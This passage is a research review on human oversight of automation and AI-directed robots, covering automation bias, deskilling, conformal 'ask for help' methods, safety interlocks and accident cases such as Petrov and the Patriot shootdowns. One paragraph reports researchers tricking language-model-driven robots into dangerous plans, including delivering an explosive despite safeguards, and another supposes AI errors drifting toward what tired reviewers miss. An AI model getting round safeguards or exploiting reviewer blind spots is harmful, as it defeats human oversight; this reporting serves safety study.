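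Haste explains some of the misses. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "nothing there", and sometimes answer before they have finished looking. If they can correct their last answer, they catch some of these mistakes. A correction option would be easy to add to a review screen, but it can't help an operator who looked carefully and didn't recognise the fault.

All of these people were searching pictures. An operator who reviews a steam-valve setting has to judge whether a number makes sense. The effect could be smaller or larger in that task, but it is unlikely to disappear.

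### When the machine does more of the work

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared more automation with less. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised and defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The table gives the meta-analysis's average rank correlations. A value of +1 would mean that the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 that it fell with every step.

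| Measure | Correlation with more automation |
| --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 |

People performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations measure how consistently performance rose or fell as automation increased, but not by how much. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and in five of those it fell as automation increased.

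The trade-off was steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses or carries out the action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though only two of the six experiments measured it. This distinction matters for human-in-the-loop review because the machine has already chosen an action when the person gets involved. At the TotalEnergies refinery, the model only gives warnings, and people still choose what to do. The researchers suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation and so prepares them to take over.

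Most of the people in these experiments were students, which is Jamieson and Skraaning's main complaint in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They picked out the four experiments that used other people, such as air traffic controllers and airline pilots. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that there is a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a breakdown in simple tasks that students learn in a few hours, but not in complex work.

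*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant. Software automated varying amounts of the work. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, but their workload and their performance after a failure didn't change measurably.

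Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment couldn't show what happens when the software guiding the crews is wrong. The software had kept working while a valve in the simulated plant failed to close, and software that works properly may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They also pointed out that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, and that it tested awareness by asking which readings were important rather than what the readings were. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

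The point about the valve seems especially relevant to reviewers, whose job is to notice when the machine is wrong, but it only removes a piece of evidence against the trade-off. It doesn't show that trained crews face the trade-off, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open for real workplaces.

It is unclear whether laboratory experiments overstate or understate how well operators catch a machine's mistakes. A student loses nothing by following a wrong instruction, while an operator who follows one may get someone killed. The operator also knows the plant and can phone a colleague. But Skitka's students met a failure every five or six minutes and knew they were being tested, whereas an operator may use the same program for years without seeing it make a serious mistake. Researchers can't create a real emergency to test operators. Simulators come closer to the real job, but their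 crews know that the reactor isn't real and probably expect something to go wrong.

### Losing the skill to check

A person's ability to check a machine may also fade over years, which an hour-long experiment can't measure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued this in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, mainly watching for trouble and taking over when it comes.

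Operators who no longer run the plant by hand gradually lose the skill. They also know less about what the plant is doing at any moment, because they used to learn this by controlling it. Yet they have to take over when something abnormal has happened, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned to run it manually, but their successors will not have.

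Bainbridge argued that if a computer decides better than a person because it can weigh more information more quickly, the person can't check its decision by repeating the work and can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the largest investment in training people.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing software. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because users develop approval fatigue and also become less able to judge the underlying work as they do less of it themselves.

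Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop to Bainbridge's account, though they don't show that it has happened in a deployed system. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If the approvals come from tired reviewers, training may favour whatever tired reviewers accept, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. In Bainbridge's control room, the operator gets worse while the machine stays the same, but in this loop the machine's errors would also shift towards the ones its reviewer misses.

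They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They rightly reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a running plan. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. This is less convincing by itself, because improved agents may also make fewer errors that anyone needs to catch.

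Some of the evidence that people lose the ability to oversee AI is indirect. Some programmers report that supervising coding agents is dull and leaves them distant from the code. One study found that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. Neither measures how many errors a reviewer misses.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI arrived and 22.4 percent afterwards. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients before and after were different people, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the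 drop.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments.

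This result is reassuring about pilots' ability to fly, but less reassuring about reviewers, who seldom have to steer anything. Their job consists almost entirely of knowing what is going on and noticing when something doesn't fit, and those skills had declined more.

### Too many approvals

Skill and fatigue are separate problems, since experts can also tire of pressing "accept". In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The participants were new to the reviewing job, and each had 20 minutes to check the marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

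Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they worked out where the AI was weak and looked for mistakes there, or focused on borderline cases. The workshops were about designing a better screen and had no comparison group, so they show how people experienced the job, not how many errors they caught. Even so, after only 20 minutes, people with the expertise to grade the tests themselves disliked the most obvious way to review them, which was to check every answer.

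Concentrating on the AI's known weak points works for the errors that reviewers expect but leaves others unchecked. For example, a refinery operator who reads only recommendations for changes above a certain size would miss a small change that is dangerous because a crew is working downstream.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking the records for approval fatigue. If reviewers spend less and less time on each request but approve the same share, they may have stopped reading, or they may have learned to do the job faster. A falling number of refusals is also ambiguous, because the machine may have improved. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to know which requests were wrong.

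### What happens when people try to fix it

Skitka's group tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students and the same simulated aircraft. Some students flew alone and others with a co-pilot, who was also responsible for watching the display and did multiplication problems in between. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

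None of this made a significant difference. Pairs made as many errors as people who worked alone, which fits process engineers' doubts about adding a second checker. Students did follow fewer wrong instructions if they were told beforehand that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and which two kinds of error result. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training, so the share they stopped was 57 percent rather than 36. But they overlooked as many unannounced events as everyone else.

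**Planted errors.** Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting bursts of searches in which targets were common and people were told immediately whether they were right. This also increased false alarms, which for a reviewer would mean rejecting good actions.

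*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, spread the planted targets out instead. In the first experiment, people looked for a letter T among Ls. They missed fewer of the rare Ts when the researchers mixed in planted trials, which had known targets, and gave feedback after each one. In the second, people looked for two rare letters, T and O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the planted trials. People improved more on the letter they had practised more.

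A refinery that plants stuck-thermometer errors in its program's recommendations should therefore expect operators to get better at spotting stuck thermometers, but perhaps not other faults. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted errors did not improve the detection of targets compared with having two people screen each image. Planted errors can still be used to measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, provided they resemble real errors and can't reach the equipment if the reviewer accepts them.

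*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports two further remedies in its title. Employers can work on motivation, but false feedback would be awkward in a control room, where operators need to believe what their screens show.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose changes to a meal that would cut its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some designs forced people to think before relying on the advice, for example by showing it only after they had made their own decision. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ones that simply showed the advice and an explanation. However, they liked these designs less, and gave the worst ratings to those that reduced overreliance most.

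Having operators enter their own steam-valve setting before seeing the program's would also create a record of how often the two disagree. But operators would then have to work out every setting themselves, which removes much of the reason for having the program, so this approach probably makes sense only for a few important decisions.

**Showing uncertainty.** *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested 30 pilots in a simulator. Ice was building up on the aircraft, and an automated aid advised them how to respond. Compared with pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, those who saw a continuously updated display of its confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their response when the advice was wrong.

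This works only if the machine reports lower confidence when it is wrong. If a thermometer is stuck at a plausible reading, a program might recommend 45 percent and report complete confidence, and the display would then discourage the operator from checking.

Mitchell and colleagues propose moving reviewers between tasks, enforcing breaks and having people regularly do the work without AI, but they do not claim to have tested these measures on reviewers. Rotation should help with boredom, though a reviewer who has just arrived knows less about what has been happening in the plant.

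The case for practice is stronger, since unused skills tend to fade, but the benefit depends on what people practise. The airline pilots had kept their hand-flying skills but had more trouble working out where they were and what to do next. For the distillation column, the equivalent practice would be for operators to choose the steam setting themselves for an occasional shift, with the program's recommendations switched off. Practice in turning the valve by hand would improve their ability to review much less.

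## Trials of robots that wait for approval or ask for help

Reviewers tire when they have to approve everything, so several research groups have built robots that ask a person for help only when they seem to need it. This is one of four ways to involve a person in a robot's work. If a kitchen robot has to heat soup, for example, a person could approve the whole plan before the robot moves, or approve only the risky steps, such as switching on the microwave. The robot could also work alone and ask which bowl to use if it is unsure, as some driverless cars ask staff in a remote centre for help. Or a person could take over with a joystick when the robot gets stuck.

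Approving the whole plan means fewer interruptions, but the approval also covers actions that nobody foresaw, as with a refinery's shift plan. A robot that asks for help only when it is unsure takes up the least attention, but its software determines which of its decisions anyone sees.

In *Human-Robot Interaction in GenAI Architectures via the Agent-Client Protocol* (2026), a language model directed a robot around an office. The robot drove to its destination without asking, then paused for permission before it spoke, because the developers wanted to keep the office quiet. This shows that software can require approval for one kind of action and not for the rest. The trial didn't test whether people refuse the right actions.

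Nobody could approve every movement of a busy robot. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) note in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each movement would need almost 14 hours to check them all.

Roboticists also use "human in the loop" to describe people who help train a robot. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, review research in which people demonstrate tasks, work alongside the robot or score its performance. A robot trained this way may need no approval once it is at work.

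### How KnowNo decides when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that much of the later work builds on. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot then goes through four steps.

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
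2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right. The probability it gives to each letter serves as its confidence in that action.
3. The software discards every option whose confidence falls below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose. The person can supply a different action if E is among the options, and stops the robot if the right action is missing.

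The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing sets of answers that include the right one at a chosen rate. Engineers collect practice cases, label the right action in each, and record how much confidence the model gave it. Suppose they have nine cases, in which those confidences were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The formula for the threshold's place in this list is:

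place = (number of practice cases + 1) × target rate, rounded up

For a target of 80 percent, the calculation is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-highest confidence is 0.30, so the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.30.

This works even if the model's confidences are inaccurate. If a new case comes from the same source as the nine, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth alongside them. The right action falls below the threshold only if the case ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 2 in 10 chance of happening.

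The table applies this threshold to three invented instructions. The person wants the plastic bowl each time.

| Instruction | Confidence in plastic bowl | Confidence in metal bowl | Options that remain | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Heat the bowl" | 0.50 | 0.35 | Both | Asks |
| "Heat the plastic bowl" | 0.88 | 0.07 | Plastic | Heats the plastic bowl |
| "Heat the soup bowl" | 0.25 | 0.65 | Metal | Heats the metal bowl |

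In the third case, the robot makes a dangerous mistake without giving anyone a chance to refuse. With a target of 90 percent, the threshold would drop to 0.10, both bowls would remain as options, and the robot would ask for help. Engineers can therefore lower the error rate by letting the robot ask more questions.

Ren and colleagues used 400 practice cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones. For multi-step tasks, they scored each case by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right action, so that the target applied to the whole task. If it applied to each step separately, the errors would add up.

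### What happened in the trials

A simulated robot arm rearranged blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions, such as to move "a few blocks". The researchers tested each method 200 times in each of three settings. KnowNo came closest overall to the 85 percent target. At some success rates it needed up to 24 percent less help than a simpler method that adds up the model's raw confidences.

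The researchers also tried KnowNo on real robots. One arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. A mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects and put some of them in drawers or bins.

| | Food sorting, KnowNo | Food sorting, no help | Kitchen, KnowNo | Kitchen, no help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target success rate | 75% | none | 85% | none |
| Trials with a correct plan | 76% | 41% | 87% | 62% |
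| Trials where the robot completed the task | 74% | 38% | 76% | 51% |
| Trials where the robot asked for help | 92% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the completion rate in food sorting, but the robot asked in almost every trial. The researchers deliberately made the tasks ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions would probably ask less often. In the kitchen, the robot's plans met the target, but its completed tasks fell short because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

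KnowNo makes up for a poor model by asking for help more often. When the researchers replaced the kitchen robot's model with GPT-3.5, without running the physical robot, plans were still correct 87 percent of the time, but the share of cases that needed help rose from 67 to 86 percent. A plant that installed a poor model would still reach its target success rate in theory, but its reviewers would have much more work.

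### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on new situations coming from the same source as the practice cases. An engineer who calibrates a robot in one kitchen can't rely on that threshold in a kitchen with different objects and users. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers correctly.

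The experiments on automation bias make the last assumption doubtful. If people chose the wrong option one time in ten when the kitchen robot asked, up to 7 more trials in every 100 would fail. KnowNo may reduce the bias somewhat, because it asks people to choose between options instead of accepting a single recommendation.

The guarantee also counts all failures equally. A task fails harmlessly when someone stops the robot because the right option is missing, but a robot that heats a metal bowl without asking for help may start a fire. A robot that succeeds in 85 percent of cases could fail every time metal is involved, if those cases make up less than 15 percent of the total.

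Refinery operators would want a much higher target than 85 percent, which requires far more practice cases: at least 999 for a target of 99.9 percent. With exactly 999, the threshold is the lowest confidence that the model gave to the right action in any of them, so a single case with very low confidence could make the robot ask about almost everything.

### Robots that can't do what they planned

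*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The robot arm generates ten possible motions, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each. An AI model describes the results in words and judges which fit the instruction. As in KnowNo, the robot acts if one option remains and asks if several do. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and later trains on that person's corrections.

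The researchers had the arm put a cup into one of two bins and insert a table leg into one of two holes. The table shows the average share of each run that needed a person.

| Who decided when to intervene | Cup | Table leg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The new method | 6% | 5% |
| A person who watched throughout | 10% | 6% |
| A program that asked for help when several trained controllers disagreed | 16% | 26% |

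On the table-leg task, the method had only a small advantage over having a person watch the robot, and the researchers counted each question as only one time step because answering is easier than steering. But the person watching had to pay attention for the whole run, and the results table doesn't include that effort.

The study also shows that the AI model can be overconfident when all its options are similar. For example, someone might tell the robot to use the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten motions put the leg in the right-hand hole, the model tends to approve that hole confidently, even though the person may be left-handed. The researchers reduced this overconfidence by having the model first list what the person might mean.

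### Robots that offer no options

KnowNo needs a short list of actions, which some newer robots don't produce. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Its errors often build up gradually, for example as the gripper drifts away from a carrot, so there may be no single wrong choice for a person to correct.

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained small programs to predict when such a robot needs help, based on how uncertain the model is about each part of its command. One program learned from steps that people had labelled as needing help or not, and another learned only from whether each run succeeded. The researchers compared both with conformal prediction based on a single uncertainty score for each step.

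| Method | Share of steps needing help that it caught | Share of its requests that were necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on labelled steps | 78% | 80% |
| Trained on success or failure of whole runs | 19% | 85% |
| Conformal prediction | 82% | 32% |

Conformal prediction caught slightly more of the steps that needed help, but about two in three of its requests were unnecessary. A reviewer who got that many false requests would probably start to ignore them. When the researchers moved objects or introduced unfamiliar ones, all the methods did worse and the statistical guarantee no longer applied. A robot is especially likely to need help in unfamiliar conditions like these.

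### Whether the person can help

A robot may correctly detect that it is in trouble but ask for help from someone who can't do much about it. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an alert system to estimate both whether the robot would make progress alone and whether a person's intervention would help. They tested it with 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. The participants also had to check whether the robot had identified objects correctly, so they couldn't watch its movements all the time.

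Each person completed three ten-minute sessions. One had no alerts, and another had alerts based on fixed rules, such as when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a useful intervention | none | 47% | 63% |
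| Reported workload (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned alerts, people got more done with fewer interruptions. This is good evidence for having robots ask for help selectively when the operator is busy, though the trial measured exploration, not accidents. A stuck robot usually does no harm, but a robot that is about to do something dangerous should stop if its operator is unlikely to help. An alert system trained for exploration may let it continue.

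How often a robot asks for help is a poor measure of its safety, because engineers can change it by adjusting a threshold. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers publish details of the detector and its calibration data along with the intervention rate.

### When a language model's words become motion

If a chatbot recommends heating soup in a metal bowl, nothing happens unless someone follows the advice, and most people wouldn't. The reader acts as an unplanned reviewer. When the same model directs a robot, software turns its words into motion, and no one reviews them first unless the designers add an approval step.

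How easily a person can review a robot's decisions depends on what the model does. According to *open questions in physical ai safety*, a model can interpret what the cameras see, plan the steps of a task, or control the motors directly. A person can read a plan in words and refuse it, but can't do the same with motor commands, because nobody can tell from a list of joint positions that the bowl is metal. Yuan and colleagues' written predictions would give a reviewer something to read, but not an independent source of information.

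Training a model to refuse harmful text doesn't solve this, because an instruction like "put the bowl in the microwave" contains no harmful text, and whether it is dangerous to follow depends on what the bowl is made of.

Researchers have also tested whether people can deliberately make these robots produce dangerous plans. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes such tests by its author and American colleagues, and warns that people can trick the robots because the robots use human language to plan their actions. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* reports that researchers persuaded a chatbot to deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's limits on the robot's behaviour. These results show that the safeguards can fail when someone attacks them, but not how often a robot makes a dangerous plan for an ordinary user.

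Human review helps against such attacks only if the reviewer is someone other than the attacker, since a person who orders a robot to do harm will also approve its plan. The reviewer needs to see the purpose of the task as well as its steps, because "carry the box to the lobby" looks harmless whatever is in the box.

### Hazards too fast for a reviewer

A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 metres before a person who takes 2 seconds to react can stop it. Many arms can't reach that far, so the person can't stop the movement in time. Approving the movement beforehand doesn't help if someone steps in front of the arm afterwards.

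Where robots work near people without a fence, engineers can instead use sensors to keep a minimum distance between them. If the distance becomes too short, the robot slows down or stops automatically. The usual calculation is roughly:

minimum distance = v × (t + b) + w × t + d + m

Here *v* is the speed at which a person approaches and *w* is the robot's speed. *t* is the time the sensors and controls take to react, *b* is the time the robot takes to stop, and *d* is how far it moves while stopping. *m* is a margin for outstretched arms and measurement errors. Engineers commonly assume that people approach at 1.6 metres per second.

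Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the sensors and controls react in 0.1 seconds, and the arm takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the minimum distance is about 1.1 metres. If a person with a stop button replaced the sensors and took 2 seconds to react, the minimum distance would be about 6 metres.

A robot can also stand still whenever someone is in its area. Its power can stay on so that it resumes quickly, while a separate safety system checks that it doesn't move. The 2025 American robot standard calls this a "supervised standstill", according to Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025). The standard also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The new term makes sense because an arm that is safe beside a person when it holds a sponge may not be safe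 when it holds a knife.

These automatic stops, called interlocks, need their own sensors, because if one vision system both guides the arm and triggers the stop, missing a person could make it fail at both. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models designed to stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but cautions that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues for a safety system separate from the navigation AI.

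A distance rule works whatever the robot is planning, but it prevents only collisions. The robot could still heat the metal bowl as long as nobody stood too close. The rule also can't protect a patient whom a robot has to lift. That robot needs limits on its force and speed, and someone may still need to approve the lift.

### People who follow a robot that has made mistakes

Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether a robot's visible mistakes make people more careful, in a 2016 experiment that Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes. They had 42 volunteers, most of them students, each follow a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

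After the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had just watched it make a mistake.

The researchers then tried more serious failures with smaller groups. They told several volunteers that the robot had broken down, and some still followed it. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

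The researchers suggest that people under time pressure saw the robot as an authority figure. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Parasuraman's participants likewise caught far more failures when the automation's reliability varied, so mistakes sometimes keep people alert.

The volunteers had some reason to follow the robot. They could see smoke in the hallway, and a guide robot might well lead them to a closer exit. A robot that is bad at finding a conference room can also still be good at finding a way out. The result is still worrying for plants that rely on bystanders or operators to object when a robot gets something wrong, because people in an emergency have little time to check and a strong reason to accept any clear instruction.

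### Withdrawing approval halfway through

A person may approve an action and then change their mind while the robot is carrying it out. In the office demonstration, the user told the robot to return to its starting point, then remembered something else to pass on and cancelled the order. The robot stopped at once and took a new instruction. Stopping is usually safe for a small wheeled robot in an office, but it can be dangerous for an arm holding a heavy part above a worker, or for a humanoid in mid-stride that needs power to stay upright.

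Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, advises engineers to decide beforehand how a robot should end each action if it loses approval. Existing standards and equipment may provide part of the answer. ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, and PackML, a standard for packaging machines, define ways to hold or stop a process, and many valves move to a set position when they lose power. Engineers still need to check that these cover every action the robot can take.

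A robot that has only lost approval can still put down what it is holding, whereas a faulty robot may be unable to move safely. But a movement the robot can make safely may be the one the operator wants to prevent. For example, if an operator stops a robot from pouring molten metal into the wrong mould, the robot should tip the ladle back, even though finishing the pour might be the smoothest movement. When operators approve an action, they therefore also need to approve how the robot will back out of it if it loses approval.

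Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing this by withdrawing approval at random moments and comparing the robot's response to the approved exit. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. If it takes half a second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 50 centimetres before it begins to respond.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* proposes calculating a humanoid robot's safety zones from its speed, the height of its centre of gravity and the floor's friction. The robot would slow down early to avoid an abrupt emergency stop. It would also need permission from a central controller to enter parts of a site, depending on how crowded they are. This creates another problem with withdrawing permission, because a robot that loses it when an area fills up is already among the people it should avoid, and standing still may be safer than leaving.

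The robot also needs a safe way to resume. The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation* describes a factory system in which a robot stops all movement after an unexpected action. When a person can fix the problem, the robot waits for them to confirm that they have done so before it continues. The time needed to restore the work area varies considerably, so an operator who is behind schedule has a reason to confirm before checking properly.

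## What accident investigations show about human checks

Accident investigators study people who had much more to lose by missing a machine's error than volunteers in an experiment do. Recordings often let investigators reconstruct what the machine did, what the person could see and how many seconds passed. People were killed or injured in three of the five cases here. In the other two, a Soviet officer rejected a false missile warning, and a driverless car passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

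### A warning that an officer refused to pass on

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites, which detected the hot exhaust of American missiles. The computer reported one launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov had only a few minutes to tell his superiors whether it was real, because a missile would arrive in about half an hour and the country's leaders would need most of that time to decide on a response. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

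In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He had been trained to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. He knew the satellite system well, and knew the military had rushed it into service. The specialists who watched the satellites' images could not see a missile. Ground radars had detected nothing either, but they could not have detected a missile until it rose above the horizon, and Petrov made his decision before that could have happened. He later put the odds that the warning was real at about even.

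Judging by rough arithmetic, he could have been more confident. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any one night was 1 in 100,000, and the satellites falsely reported a launch on 1 night in 1,000. In 100,000 nights there would be about 100 false reports and 1 true one, so about 1 report in 100 would be true.

An officer who relied only on this arithmetic would also reject a true report, because the numbers are the same every night. To tell a real attack from a false alarm, Petrov needed evidence that would differ between the two. The satellite images were such evidence, though they came from the same satellites as the warning. The small number of missiles was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it may seem, because Soviet leaders in 1983 also feared a limited surprise strike aimed at them.

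No official report on the incident is public. The account rests mainly on the recollections of Petrov and his superior, General Yuri Votintsev, who described it in the 1990s. How close the Soviet Union came to launching anything is also unclear, because an order to fire depended on other officers and sensors as well. But Petrov did reject, within minutes, a false warning that the system reported with high confidence, and he used knowledge that was not built into the system. He was an engineer who had helped write the system's instructions, and he thought his colleagues, who were career soldiers, might have passed the warning on.

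### Patriot crews who accepted the computer's classification

Twenty years later, American air defence crews faced a similar decision and fired. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers for missiles that can shoot down aircraft or other missiles. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Another battery tracked an American fighter by mistake, so the fighter's pilot bombed the radar.

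Patriot's computer compares the speed, height and path of each object on the radar with those of known threats. The crew see the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The battery also sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. On 23 March the computer classified the Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait, as a missile designed to home in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the coded signal. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what seemed to be a weapon aimed at them.

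The crew was the human in the loop but had very little to check. The icon showed them the computer's conclusion, and the lack of a transponder reply seemed to confirm it. But neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would reply. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry thought that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. That single fault would have removed the best evidence that the aircraft was friendly, both for the computer's classification and for the crew's check of it.

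The board found that the crew had followed their rules. Their instructors had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on recognising threats in general and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had no direct access to a wider view of nearby air traffic. The computer's criteria covered radar-homing missiles from around the world, and were broader than the threat from Iraq required. The board concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

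The Navy F/A-18 pilot's death followed a different sequence, according to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*. The computer reported a ballistic missile where there was none, and a headquarters told the battery to make its launchers ready. The officers probably meant only to prepare for a decision, but the battery was set to fire automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had accepted a wrong proposal, but in this case the automatic setting turned an order to prepare into approval to fire.

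A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the performance of the Patriot missile system. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that crews had given the system too much autonomy and should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and the batteries could not combine their own radar data with data from other sensors.

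The task force also noted that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which an automatic response makes sense. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low rate of misclassification could get someone killed. Petrov had reasoned this way about his satellites. The Patriot crews' training instead pushed them toward firing, and they had a more immediate reason to fire, since they expected to die if they ignored a true warning.

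More human control could also have led to deaths. The task force called Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down all nine missiles it engaged. A crew that paused over every track might have let one through. Crews might have avoided part of this trade-off by following a slower procedure for suspected radar-homing missiles than for ballistic ones, but only if the computer could distinguish the two, and it had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

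*Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that an Army Research Laboratory team recommended redesigning the automation around effective operator control and reconsidering how much expertise a Patriot crew needs. The Army's board of inquiry had also raised the question of expertise. The two recommendations depend on each other, because a crew with a larger role in the decision can still accept whatever icon the system displays if they don't know how a descending Tornado jet differs from a missile on radar.

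### Milford Haven and alarm floods

Operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had hours to respond instead of a minute. On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the refinery. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. During the disturbance, the liquid outlet valve on one of the unit's vessels closed, but the control system showed it as open.

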